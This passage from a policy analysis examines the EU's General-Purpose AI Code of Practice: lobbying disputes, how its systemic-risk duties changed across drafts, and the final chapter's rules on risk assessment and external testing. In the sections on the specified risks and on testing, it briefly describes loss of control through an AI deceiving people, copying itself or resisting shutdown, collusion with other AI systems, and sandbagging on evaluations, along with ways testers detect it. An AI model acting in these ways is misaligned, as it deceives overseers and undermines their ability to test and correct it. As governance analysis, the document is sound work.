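The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated their lobbying, or at least copied from the same source. It is weaker evidence that their lobbying caused the change. The companies had sent these papers to member states, which had little influence on the drafting, although they may well have made the same argument to the chairs. There was also a respectable legal case for the change. The Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and far simpler software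 can also discriminate in hiring or lending. The chairs could have reached the same conclusion without any lobbying, or accepted the companies' argument because they thought it was right.

The report found a similar pattern in the copyright section, where firm requirements became promises of "reasonable efforts". One source, from an AI governance non-profit, said that companies had also resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". So companies seem to have lobbied hardest over training data rather than the systemic-risk duties.

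The two groups also objected to the contractors the AI Office had hired to support the process: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Wavestone had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services and calls itself a key partner of Google and Microsoft. The think tank's paying members included the largest technology companies. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

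Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. Summarising was the most sensitive of these tasks, because a summary can leave out an awkward point without anyone noticing. The campaign group did not show that this happened. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom it consulted, said that ties to companies are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem.

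Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious accusation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* at the end of June, days before the code was published. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". If that is true, some companies could negotiate over the wording while everyone else had only the draft of 11 March. Paul Nemitz was a senior Commission official until that year and may have had good sources, and Amin Oueslati followed the AI Act for the think tank The Future Society. But they cited no document or witness. The bilateral meetings alone would prove little, since the chairs were allowed to meet anyone.

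Nemitz and Oueslati also explained that the companies had influence because some people in the EU had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it. A company could therefore ask for concessions in return for its signature. Meta had said in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. The companies had this bargaining power because the code was voluntary, and they would still have had it if the AI Office had given every organisation the same number of meetings.

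Critics of the process had nothing comparable to withhold. Reporters Without Borders withdrew. Other organisations stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker without them, although their presence helped the Commission present the process as inclusive.

### The Commission's reply

The Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others, Kroet reported. That denial is hard to accept, because the Commission's announcements describe the workshops as an opportunity for providers in addition to the meetings open to all. EU officials also rejected the claim that industry pressure had weakened the code, according to a July 2025 report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

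It would have been better to admit the unequal access and defend it. Article 56(3) gives providers a stronger claim to take part than outsiders have, and only providers can sign the code and have to carry it out. They also know things the chairs needed to know, such as how long a thorough test of a new model takes and which security measures would stop their researchers from working. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise: the AI Office included civil society, though it didn't have to, and gave providers direct access in exchange.

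This is a good argument for holding separate workshops, but not for keeping their content from the other participants. The AI Office never suggested that it was, and it promised minutes from the start. The Commission later listed five sets of workshop minutes among the documents it held, so the minutes evidently existed. If Corporate Europe Observatory's sources are right that participants did not receive them, the AI Office failed to provide the one safeguard it had offered against companies getting their way in private.

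### The opposite complaint

Companies complained that the process was biased against them. Google told the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, called the draft rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous" and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society".

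That description fits the chairs only loosely, because most of them were university researchers and none represented a campaign group. Google was right about the numbers, but the code wasn't decided by vote, and a few dozen companies with regular access to the chairs could easily have more influence than hundreds of organisations without it. Still, the companies had less control than they'd had over the EU's earlier codes, where they largely decided for themselves what to promise. This time the AI Office had barred anyone with a financial interest from the drafting.

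Their main objection was that the chairs had gone beyond the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft made the same argument in their lobbying papers. In April, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to oppose the code. Many European companies also thought both the Act and the code went too far, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), and on 3 July the chief executives of 46 of them called for a delay.

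Whether the companies were right depends on how one reads Article 55. For example, it requires testing that reflects the state of the art but does not mention outside testers. A chair who believes that good testing now includes outsiders will read a rule on external evaluation as explaining that duty, while a company that tests its own models will read it as adding a new one. Because the Act is so vague, almost any precise measure invites this objection. The chairs could have avoided it only by writing a code as vague as the law, which would have been useless to the companies too.

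The code may fall short of the Act in at least one place. An MEP complained that the Act obliges providers to keep information on the energy used to develop a model, while the code allows exceptions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, the resulting inquiry opened on 19 February 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to explain its position more clearly. The dispute is about documentation and does not affect the systemic-risk duties.

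Civil society objected largely to the drafting procedure and the companies largely to the code's content, so both could be right. Their complaints don't show that the code is balanced, because a text can draw complaints from both sides and still favour one of them.

### Accountability without a vote

The code was arguably legitimate because experts without a commercial stake wrote it, hundreds of organisations commented on it, and companies remained free to reject it. The Commission and the AI Board, where elected governments are represented, then had to find it adequate. The MEPs who had led the Parliament's work on the Act criticised the lobbying but called the result "a compromise that retains core protections".

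The number of participants adds less to the code's legitimacy than the Commission's announcements imply. Participants gave the chairs a great deal of information, but the chairs did not have to act on any comment or explain why they rejected it. Chatham House also recorded the view that the speed of the drafting and the technical knowledge it required kept some civil society groups from contributing. Approval by the Commission and the Board is a better source of legitimacy, because governments and MEPs can hold those bodies to account. But the Board had about three weeks to assess a finished text, and rejecting it would have left companies without a code on the day their duties began.

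It is therefore hard to say who is responsible for the code's content. The chairs wrote it but could not give it legal effect, the companies could sign it or refuse, and the Commission and the Board could only judge the result. If a safeguard disappeared between the third draft and the final text, the chairs can say they needed a text that companies would sign, the companies can say they did not write it, and the Commission can say it merely received the work of independent experts.

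The last of these answers would be the least convincing. In March, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described the AI Office as playing "a pivotal role throughout the process", although the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) later said that the Commission had "received" the code from 13 independent experts. The AI Office chose the experts, advised them on the law and, with the Board, assessed the code. It did not control the outcome alone, but it was the only participant involved in every stage except signing. The Commission was satisfied enough to use much the same method again. On 4 September 2025, the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025) invited applications for a second code, on AI-generated content.

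The chairs know most about the drafting, but each signed a declaration that forbids disclosing its details until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Some confidentiality was sensible, because companies would not have discussed their security measures or unreleased models in front of people who might repeat what they heard. But the rule also covers the AI Office's own part in the drafting, so the AI Office decides whether the chairs may describe what it did. By 2030 the code should have gone through at least two reviews, and the people revising it will have to work without a public account of why the first version came out as it did.

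Outsiders can compare the drafts to see what changed, but they cannot establish who asked for a particular change, whether the chairs made it because they were persuaded or because a company threatened not to sign, or whether the AI Office's legal advice left them any choice. They also cannot check the most important factual claim in the dispute, that some companies saw the text between March and July, though a few emails might settle it.

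EU law on access to documents offers a partial way around the confidentiality rule. In December 2025 a researcher asked the Commission for participant lists, meeting records, written comments and the contractors' tasks. The Commission missed its extended deadline and then proposed limiting the request to 15 documents. The researcher objected that this was too few for a process that had produced hundreds of submissions, and the Commission later sent several batches of files. Requests like this may eventually show what companies said in the workshops, but they are less likely to reveal what was said in private calls or oral legal advice, because there may be no document to release.

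## How the systemic-risk duties changed from draft to draft

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the chairs cut the list of risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess from six to four. They also dropped performance indicators and reduced whistleblower protection from a commitment to an example of good practice. But they kept external evaluation despite the companies' objections and tightened the duty to look for risks beyond the list.

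The chairs explained many of their changes in notes within the second and third drafts, often describing what companies or other participants had asked for but rarely naming them. The final chapter has no such notes, so explanations for changes made after March 2025 are mostly guesswork.

The table compares only the systemic-risk duties in the chairs' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) with those in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues published in July 2025.

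| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every provider must assess | Six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Five: automated AI research becomes part of "loss of human oversight" | Four: discrimination comes off the list | The same four |
| Rights, discrimination and democracy | Discrimination on the list; democracy covered under manipulation; privacy optional | Discrimination still on the list; privacy among risks "for consideration" | Discrimination joins privacy on the secondary list | Providers search for risks to rights and society, but these have no separate place among the four |
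| External evaluation | "Sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Only if the model may add risk or the provider lacks expertise | Required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Required, with two exceptions |
| Performance indicators | Planned | More than 30 examples | None | None |
| Public disclosure | Risk policies and model reports, with redactions | Model cards can replace the reports | Relevant information "where necessary" | Summaries "if and insofar as necessary" |
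| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | The same, with the main duties in EU law spelled out | No retaliation against workers who inform the authorities | Examples of a healthy risk culture |
| Smaller firms | A promise of simpler compliance | Lighter governance targets | Alternative testing standards, by agreement with the AI Office | Possible reporting exemptions and help with external evaluation |
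| Number of commitments | 17, then called measures | 19 | 16 | 10 |

The final chapter has ten commitments, down from sixteen in the third draft, mostly because the chairs rearranged duties rather than removing them. They merged the commitments on documentation and public transparency and moved five others into measures or appendices. Under four of those five, signatories must still assess risk throughout a model's life, review their own risk policies, arrange external evaluation and notify the AI Office. Only the commitment on retaliation against workers lost its binding force.

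Some participants had asked for a simpler text. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for "further streamlining and simplification" and described some provisions as overly complex or going beyond the Act. The chairs may have been responding to such requests, but they had already said in the third draft that they expected the final version to be clearer.

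### The list of risks

In the first draft, the chairs listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic. They had not yet settled the criteria for deciding whether a risk is systemic, and asked participants what those criteria should be.

The chairs gave their own criteria a month later. Some came from the Act's definition, and others concerned whether the harm could happen fast, set off further harms, be irreversible, or result from the actions of a few people. The chairs also asked whether major international reports recognised the risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had shown how.

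The second draft narrowed two of the six risks. Manipulation had at first included loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge", but now covered only large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, that depended on a model's advanced capabilities. The chairs kept discrimination but excluded intentional misuse and lawful expression. They also made automated AI research, which they feared could speed up AI development unpredictably, an example of losing human oversight.

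The third draft removed discrimination from the list of risks, as Google and Microsoft had wanted, but their lobbying may not have been the cause. The new rule on unlisted risks suggests a legal reason. A provider had to select such a risk only if it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model, and the chairs may have concluded that discrimination often failed this test.

The third draft attached heavier duties to listed risks. For each one, companies had to define measurable systemic risk tiers, including at least one at which the risk would be unacceptable. The second draft had required tiers for every risk a company identified. In the fuller version of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs explained that participants had told them tiers might not suit other risks. A company that found an unlisted systemic risk, such as discrimination,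 would still have needed criteria for accepting it, but not measurable tiers.

The chairs also made it harder for signatories to ignore unlisted risks. The first draft stated that signatories "may identify" further systemic risks. The second required them to consider a secondary list, including privacy violations and child sexual abuse material. The third required them to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, if it met the capability test. Under the final chapter, they must search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy and democratic processes.

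Discrimination therefore has a weaker position than it had in 2024. A company must still include it in its search for systemic risks, but if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, it need not analyse the matter further. It cannot do this for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control.

### Which risks count under Article 3(65)

The chairs' criteria contain the fullest case for a short list of risks. Safety teams have limited time and every listed risk requires expensive testing, so it makes sense to concentrate on harms that are severe, hard to reverse and closely tied to what the most advanced models can do. Developers can also test for some of these harms before release, for example by checking whether a model helps people plan an attack with a biological weapon. Discrimination in hiring depends much more on how an employer uses the model, so the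 developer may find it hard to measure.

The case against a short list is that it neglects harms people already suffer. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology objected that discrimination and privacy were missing from the mandatory list. The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes effects on fundamental rights, and recital 110 mentions harmful bias and damage to privacy.

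Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, had made a related objection to the first draft. Its paper *EU AI Act* warned that effort spent on the listed risks would take resources from risks "more grounded in recent evidence". It also criticised looking at the model alone and ignoring the context in which people use it. After the third draft, Hugging Face still objected to the selected risks but welcomed plans for regular updates, because they would let companies deal with immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead.

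Article 3(65) does not fully support either side. It requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

Weapons and cyberattacks easily meet the first condition, because the danger comes from the model's ability to plan a sophisticated attack. They also threaten public safety. They less obviously meet the third condition, since one person could use one chatbot to prepare an attack without involving any other company. But the dangerous capability can carry over to every product built on the model, which is probably enough.

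Loss of control also depends on advanced capabilities, such as working for long periods without supervision. It is harder to establish whether serious harm from it is "reasonably foreseeable", in the words of the definition. The definition does not require the harm to have happened already, but a company or regulator still needs some evidence of how it could happen. Manipulation, at least in its narrower form, fits the definition more easily because persuasion is a capability, it can harm democratic rights, and it can spread through many products.

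Discrimination fits the second and third conditions well. The Act explicitly protects fundamental rights, and a biased model can affect decisions in thousands of companies that have never trained a model. In the second draft, the chairs gave the example of models transferring discriminatory patterns to "many downstream systems".

Discrimination is hard to fit under the first condition because Article 3(65) refers to capabilities. The chairs described it as a risk from model "propensities", meaning tendencies in how a model behaves, and a weak model can be just as biased as a strong one.

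A good argument for listing discrimination is that "specific to" cannot mean "found only in", because hacking and propaganda existed long before advanced AI. If the phrase means that advanced capabilities make a risk materially worse, discrimination could qualify, since employers and banks may let capable models make decisions they would not leave to weaker ones. But whether this happens depends on how people use a particular model, so the argument supports assessing discrimination case by case more than treating it as a systemic risk of every advanced model. Recital 110 strengthens the case for listing discrimination, but a recital cannot remove a condition from the article.

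The same reasoning limits the case for the short list. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) does not mention speed, irreversibility or ease of measurement. These are sensible grounds for deciding what to test first, but a risk that meets the definition is systemic even if nobody has a good test for it. The third draft's preamble stated that the absence of a commitment in the code does not release companies from the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. So if discrimination from a particular model meets the definition, Article 55 requires the company to address it even if the code does not list it.

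The AI Office raised a different objection in a box in the second draft. It argued that all providers, including those that do not sign the code, have to interpret systemic risk in the same way, so the criteria and lists "might ultimately be better placed" in AI Office guidelines. This was a good point, because a voluntary code cannot define a statutory term for companies that reject it. But moving the list would have given the Commission control of the most disputed part of the text, because the Commission writes its guidelines alone.

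The list of four risks stayed in the code, so a company that refuses to sign is not tied to it. The company could argue that one of the four does not apply to its model, but it would have to persuade the Commission, which could also ask about other risks.

### External evaluation

In the first draft, the chairs asked for "sufficient" independent testing before release but left open when it was appropriate and who was qualified to do it. Some participants wanted mandatory outside testing, while others, particularly providers, objected to strict mandates. According to the chairs' note in the second draft, providers said there were too few experienced evaluators and feared that outside testing would become a pre-release approval system.

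The chairs' compromise required external assessment of a risk when a provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If a provider found no qualified assessor after a good-faith effort, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could also disagree with an assessor's conclusions, as long as it recorded the disagreement. Neither the assessor nor the AI Office could use the assessment to veto a release, which addressed the fear of an approval system.

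The third draft required outside assessment except for models that were sufficiently safe. The final chapter also requires it, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. A company using the second exception must search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In this respect the final text is stricter than the second draft, which only asked the company to justify the missing assessment.

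The final text is weaker in two other ways. The third draft called for external "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", whereas the final chapter requires only the evaluations to be external. Outsiders test the model but need not review the company's whole argument that the risk is acceptable. That review may be just as important, because a company can test a model well and still misjudge what the results show.

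The final text also defines similar models more broadly. When the chairs introduced rules for reusing earlier risk analysis in the third draft, they warned that too broad a definition would "potentially open a big loop-hole". They limited the definition to models derived directly from one that had already passed the code's assessment. The final chapter no longer requires direct derivation and allows comparison with some models released before the code existed, including for external evaluation. It also disregards minor capability gains that do not materially increase risk.

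To use the exception, a company must still know the reference model well, run benchmarks, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the new model is riskier. The exception should be of little use to a company releasing a much more capable model, but it could exempt many smaller updates. The chapter gives no reason for the broader definition. It may have been meant to save companies from repeating expensive tests, or companies may have pressed for it.

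### Performance indicators

The chairs planned from the start to include key performance indicators, which Article 56 allows but does not require. In the second draft, they offered more than 30 for the systemic-risk duties as examples for discussion. One measured the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100 per cent. Another gave companies 30 days from a formal request to grant outside assessors access to a released model.

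In March 2025 the chairs removed all the indicators and told participants not to expect any in the final text. According to several notes in the third draft, they were removed because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet a target without achieving its purpose. The notes do not identify who raised the problem, but the chairs had already said in the first draft that indicators should be hard to circumvent.

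The reason is convincing for percentages, because a company could reach 100 per cent on the first indicator by identifying fewer risks. The least careful company might then get the best score. The reason is much less convincing for the 30-day limit, which a company either meets or misses. The chairs could have kept indicators of that kind.

They said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. In the final chapter, for example, signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation. A regulator can learn more about a test's quality from these samples than from a percentage.

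The second draft had indicators for repeating evaluations every six months. The chairs dropped this fixed cycle from the third draft to avoid unnecessary work, but the final chapter brought back a six-month deadline for reporting. It requires a new report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

Comparing companies remains difficult. The second draft asked companies to define their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible, but the chairs removed this because it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. The AI Office may receive detailed reports from two companies and still be unable to tell which has accepted more risk. The Commission had already had trouble comparing companies under the disinformation code.

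### Reports to the public and the AI Office

Companies' influence is clearer on disclosure, because the chairs recorded their objections. The first draft required signatories to publish their Framework, the document setting out how they manage systemic risk, and a report on each model, though they could remove dangerous details and some commercial secrets. Companies objected that publishing the model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. In the second draft, the chairs let them publish model cards instead. The chairs also presented permission to withhold sensitive commercial information as a concession, though the first draft had already allowed it.

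By the third draft, developers had to publish only where doing so helped to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The final chapter keeps that condition but requires only summaries, and none for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

The companies had a reasonable legal argument, since Article 55 does not expressly require them to publish risk assessments. But the condition for publication is vague, so a company could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report, even though outside researchers might find a mistake the Office missed.

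Providers also objected to the timing of reports to the AI Office. The first draft called for a report "ahead of" the decision it concerned, which providers thought might imply that they needed permission to release a model. The second draft made the report due when the model reached the market. The final text lets a provider send the full report up to 15 business days after that point if the provider has sent an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

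In another concession, which attracted less attention, the chairs dropped the first draft's requirement that the report sent to the AI Office be the same one the company used for its own decision. Some participants had said this was onerous and would harm internal decision-making. The chairs accepted that lawyers might start requiring approval before staff could research a risk. That danger is real, but under the revised rule the AI Office may read a document written for a regulator without seeing how the company's staff debated the release.

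### Whistleblowers and smaller firms

Whistleblower protection was expanded in the second draft and cut back sharply in the third. Participants asked the chairs to restate the main requirements of the EU's whistleblowing directive, so the second draft listed secure reporting channels, deadlines for replies and protection from retaliation. The third draft replaced the list with a short commitment not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks.

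The final chapter lists non-retaliation only as an example of an indicator of a "healthy risk culture". Signatories must promote such a culture but need not meet this particular indicator. One possible reason is that the directive already applies through Article 87 of the Act. But Article 87 covers people who report infringements of the Act, while the third draft also protected a worker who reported a dangerous capability before anyone knew whether the company had broken the law.

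Relief for smaller firms developed more steadily. The chairs promised it in the first draft, citing proportionality. In the second, they proposed, for example, that a small company could give one executive responsibility for risk management where a larger one would appoint a chief risk officer. Under the third draft, small companies that could not meet the scientific standards for evaluations could agree on an alternative with the AI Office. Hugging Face welcomed the attention to smaller firms' capacity and the Office's supporting role.

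The final chapter extends relief to "small mid-cap" companies, which are somewhat larger than the small companies already covered. Under it, both groups may be exempt from some reporting and can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. They do not get a shorter list of risks, which makes sense because a company's small size does not make its model less dangerous.

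## The final text: assessing risk and deciding whether it is acceptable

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, tests the model against them, and holds the model back if it fails. The chapter does not set the level of risk at which companies must stop. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out this procedure in the first four of the chapter's ten commitments and in three appendices.

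### The Framework

A company begins by writing its Framework, which applies to all its models. In it, the company must set out its methods for assessing risk, its criteria for accepting it, the safeguards it would need at each level of danger, and who is responsible for what. The company must also forecast when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level of danger any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether it goes ahead with a model, the company must explain how.

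The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before that model reaches the market. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once every 12 months after release, the company checks whether the Framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it, and records the reasons for any lapses. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

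While developing a model, the company runs quick, often automated tests at "trigger points" it has chosen beforehand. The code suggests defining these by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access, but does not prescribe any. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which suggests testing at every doubling of effective compute, after each stage of further training, and before giving the model new tools. The company must carry out a full assessment at least once before release, and again if something seriously undermines its earlier conclusion.

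The code partly addresses risks from internal models, which a company uses without releasing them. The Framework has to take account of models the company is developing or using, and the quick tests apply to them. *GPAI Code of Practice*, by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, therefore overstates the gap when it criticises the code for failing to address these risks. But the detailed testing rules apply only to the full assessment, whose only fixed deadline is release, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months with only the lighter checks.

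### "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

The Framework has to be "state-of-the-art", and so do the company's tests and its methods of estimating risk. Many other measures need only be "appropriate". The glossary defines both terms, along with a third that links them:

| Term | Meaning in the glossary |
|---|---|
| Best practice | The methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available at a given time |
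| State of the art | The forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice |
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative |

Suppose every large developer measures hacking ability with the same set of public puzzles, while a university has built a realistic simulation of a company network that gives better results. The puzzles are best practice, and the simulation is the state of the art. A company that uses the puzzles cannot defend itself by pointing out that its competitors use them too, because the code requires testing to be state of the art. The same defence might work where a measure need only be "appropriate", but the preamble limits it by stating that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art unless a simpler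 method can conclusively rule out the risk.

These definitions prevent the industry from setting a low standard by agreeing on one. They also leave companies unsure whether they comply, since the forefront of research keeps moving and nobody keeps an official list of what belongs to it. In the November 2025 version of its template, METR wrote of its own work: "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art".

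### Finding the risks

Every signatory has to assess four "specified" risks, whatever it thinks of their relevance to its model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or makes the resulting harm much worse. Accidents count as well as attacks.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or builds other AI systems on its own.
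- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, especially through long conversations whose influence the target can't easily detect.

The company must also search for other risks in the five areas already mentioned, from public health to society as a whole. The code's examples range from major accidents and economic security to concentration of power and animal welfare. The company lists the possible risks, examines where each might come from and how it would behave, and then decides which are systemic.

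An appendix lists 37 possible sources of risk to help with this. They include 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning, and ten tendencies, such as colluding with other AI systems. The other 13 concern the model's release and surroundings, such as the number of users or how easily someone could steal the model. A risk must still meet the Act's definition to count as systemic.

A signatory has much freedom in this open search and may conclude that no risk beyond the four specified ones qualifies. But it must describe its search to the AI Office and take account of relevant information from the Office or the scientific panel. If the Office warned companies about a new danger, a signatory would have to consider it in the search but could still decide that its model did not pose it.

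### From scenario to estimate

For each systemic risk, the code requires the company to write an "appropriate" number of scenarios, in "appropriate" detail, describing how the harm could happen. The company then gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, expert interviews and the capabilities of rival models. This information helps it design tests of the model itself. The tests must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed tasks, because fixed tasks can reveal only what their designers thought to look for.

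Estimating risk takes more than a test score. A model may be good at breaking into computers, but this causes harm only if an attacker gets access to the model, chooses a target, gets past the target's defences and does damage that the target can't quickly repair. Tracing the steps from capability to harm is called risk modelling. The code requires state-of-the-art methods for it but doesn't specify any. For cyber risks, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain factors so that an analyst can see how a change in one probability affects the rest.

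The company must then estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Under the code, it can give figures, such as a percentage range and an amount in euros, or use words, such as a risk score of "moderate" or a matrix entry combining "unlikely" with "high" impact. Words are sometimes more honest than numbers when the evidence is thin, but they are harder to check because the company decides what a term like "moderate" means.

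After release, the company continues assessing risk by gathering information on how people use the model, for example through user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. It also has to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the evaluators should be able to read that too.

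The company chooses these evaluators using criteria it must publish. But it may not take legal action against them for their findings if they follow basic rules, such as not misusing customers' data, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Outsiders can therefore contradict the company's judgement in public, although people are already using the model by then.

### Rules for testing

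The code is most specific about model evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do and tends to do. In a full assessment, these tests need three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate in the test setting. A hacking test lacks this if the model saw the answers during training, or if there are so few tasks that luck decides the score.
- **External validity:** the result is a good guide to what the model would do outside the test. A model that breaks into an undefended practice network may fail against a company whose security staff are watching.
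- **Reproducibility:** other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, which the code calls elicitation. A model that fails a task when given a simple instruction may succeed with better tools, more time or some extra training. Testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the company's scenario, and must give the model at least the tools it is likely to have in real products. The code leaves the choice of scenario largely to the company, and that choice affects how hard the company has to test. A company that imagines only amateur hackers can stop much earlier than one that imagines a well-funded criminal group.

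A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The code requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. Testers might read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or train it further on the task to see whether its score suddenly rises. Minimising the risk is a realistic aim, because a low score alone cannot prove that the model was trying.

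If the company relies on particular safeguards to make a risk acceptable, the testers have to attack those safeguards as well. They need suitable expertise, enough computing power, engineers who can fix faulty tests, and access to a version of the model with few safeguards. They also need enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and testing methods. This is not a strict minimum, but a company that gave its testers only one week would have to defend that decision.

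Independent external evaluators must also test the model before release, with comparable access, information and time. They need good information security and expertise in the particular risk. This duty does not apply if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company cannot find anyone qualified.

An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. The definition leaves unclear whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. A fee probably does not if the evaluator has many other clients. However, few organisations do this work, and one that earned most of its income from a single developer would struggle to meet the definition.

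### Similarly safe or safer models

Developers often release smaller or slightly altered versions of a model they have already assessed. The code sets lighter requirements for these versions, but a company must justify using them for each risk separately. If a new model's only real improvement is in programming, it might qualify for the lighter requirements on biological weapons but not on cyber offence.

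The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model". This has to be one that was on the market before the code's publication, or one that has passed a full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The company must also have no other reason to think the reference model's risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm;
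- it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains;
- no known difference between the two models, such as weaker safeguards, is likely to make the new one materially more dangerous.

Copies of the chapter differ on which benchmarks they require. The web version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires tests of both general and risk-specific capabilities, whereas a PDF copy of the July 2025 text requires only "relevant" tests. Even under the PDF's wording, a company that compared only general scores would find it hard to argue that they were relevant to hacking.

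A model that qualifies needs no external evaluators for that risk before or after release. The company must still identify the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If the company later learns that the reference model was not safe, it has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. That is a long time for a model that people are already using, though the company must still act on unacceptable risks in the meantime.

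### Tiers, safety margin and decision

A company decides whether a risk is acceptable mainly by using systemic risk tiers, which are levels of danger it defines in its Framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, but they can also reflect the model's tendencies or risk estimates. For risks other than the four specified ones, a company may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

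At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The final text dropped the third draft's "unacceptable" tier, so a company never has to name a capability that would make it refuse to release a model. When a model reaches the highest tier, the company can add another above it and describe the extra safeguards that the new tier would require.

Measurable tiers are easier to write for some risks than for others. METR defines its example tier for cyber offence by the length of task a model can complete, and one of its tiers for loss of control by whether a model more than doubles the speed of machine learning researchers. Its section on harmful manipulation opens with a bracketed instruction for the developer to define a measurable tier. A test can show whether a model changes people's minds in a single conversation, but measuring whether the model could sway an election is much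 harder.

The company must also include a safety margin that accounts for the possibility that the model will improve after testing, that the tests missed something, and that someone will get round the safeguards. The code does not specify how large the margin should be.

The company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. The company does not need anyone else's approval, which ALLAI considers a weakness.

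### An example: assessing cyber offence

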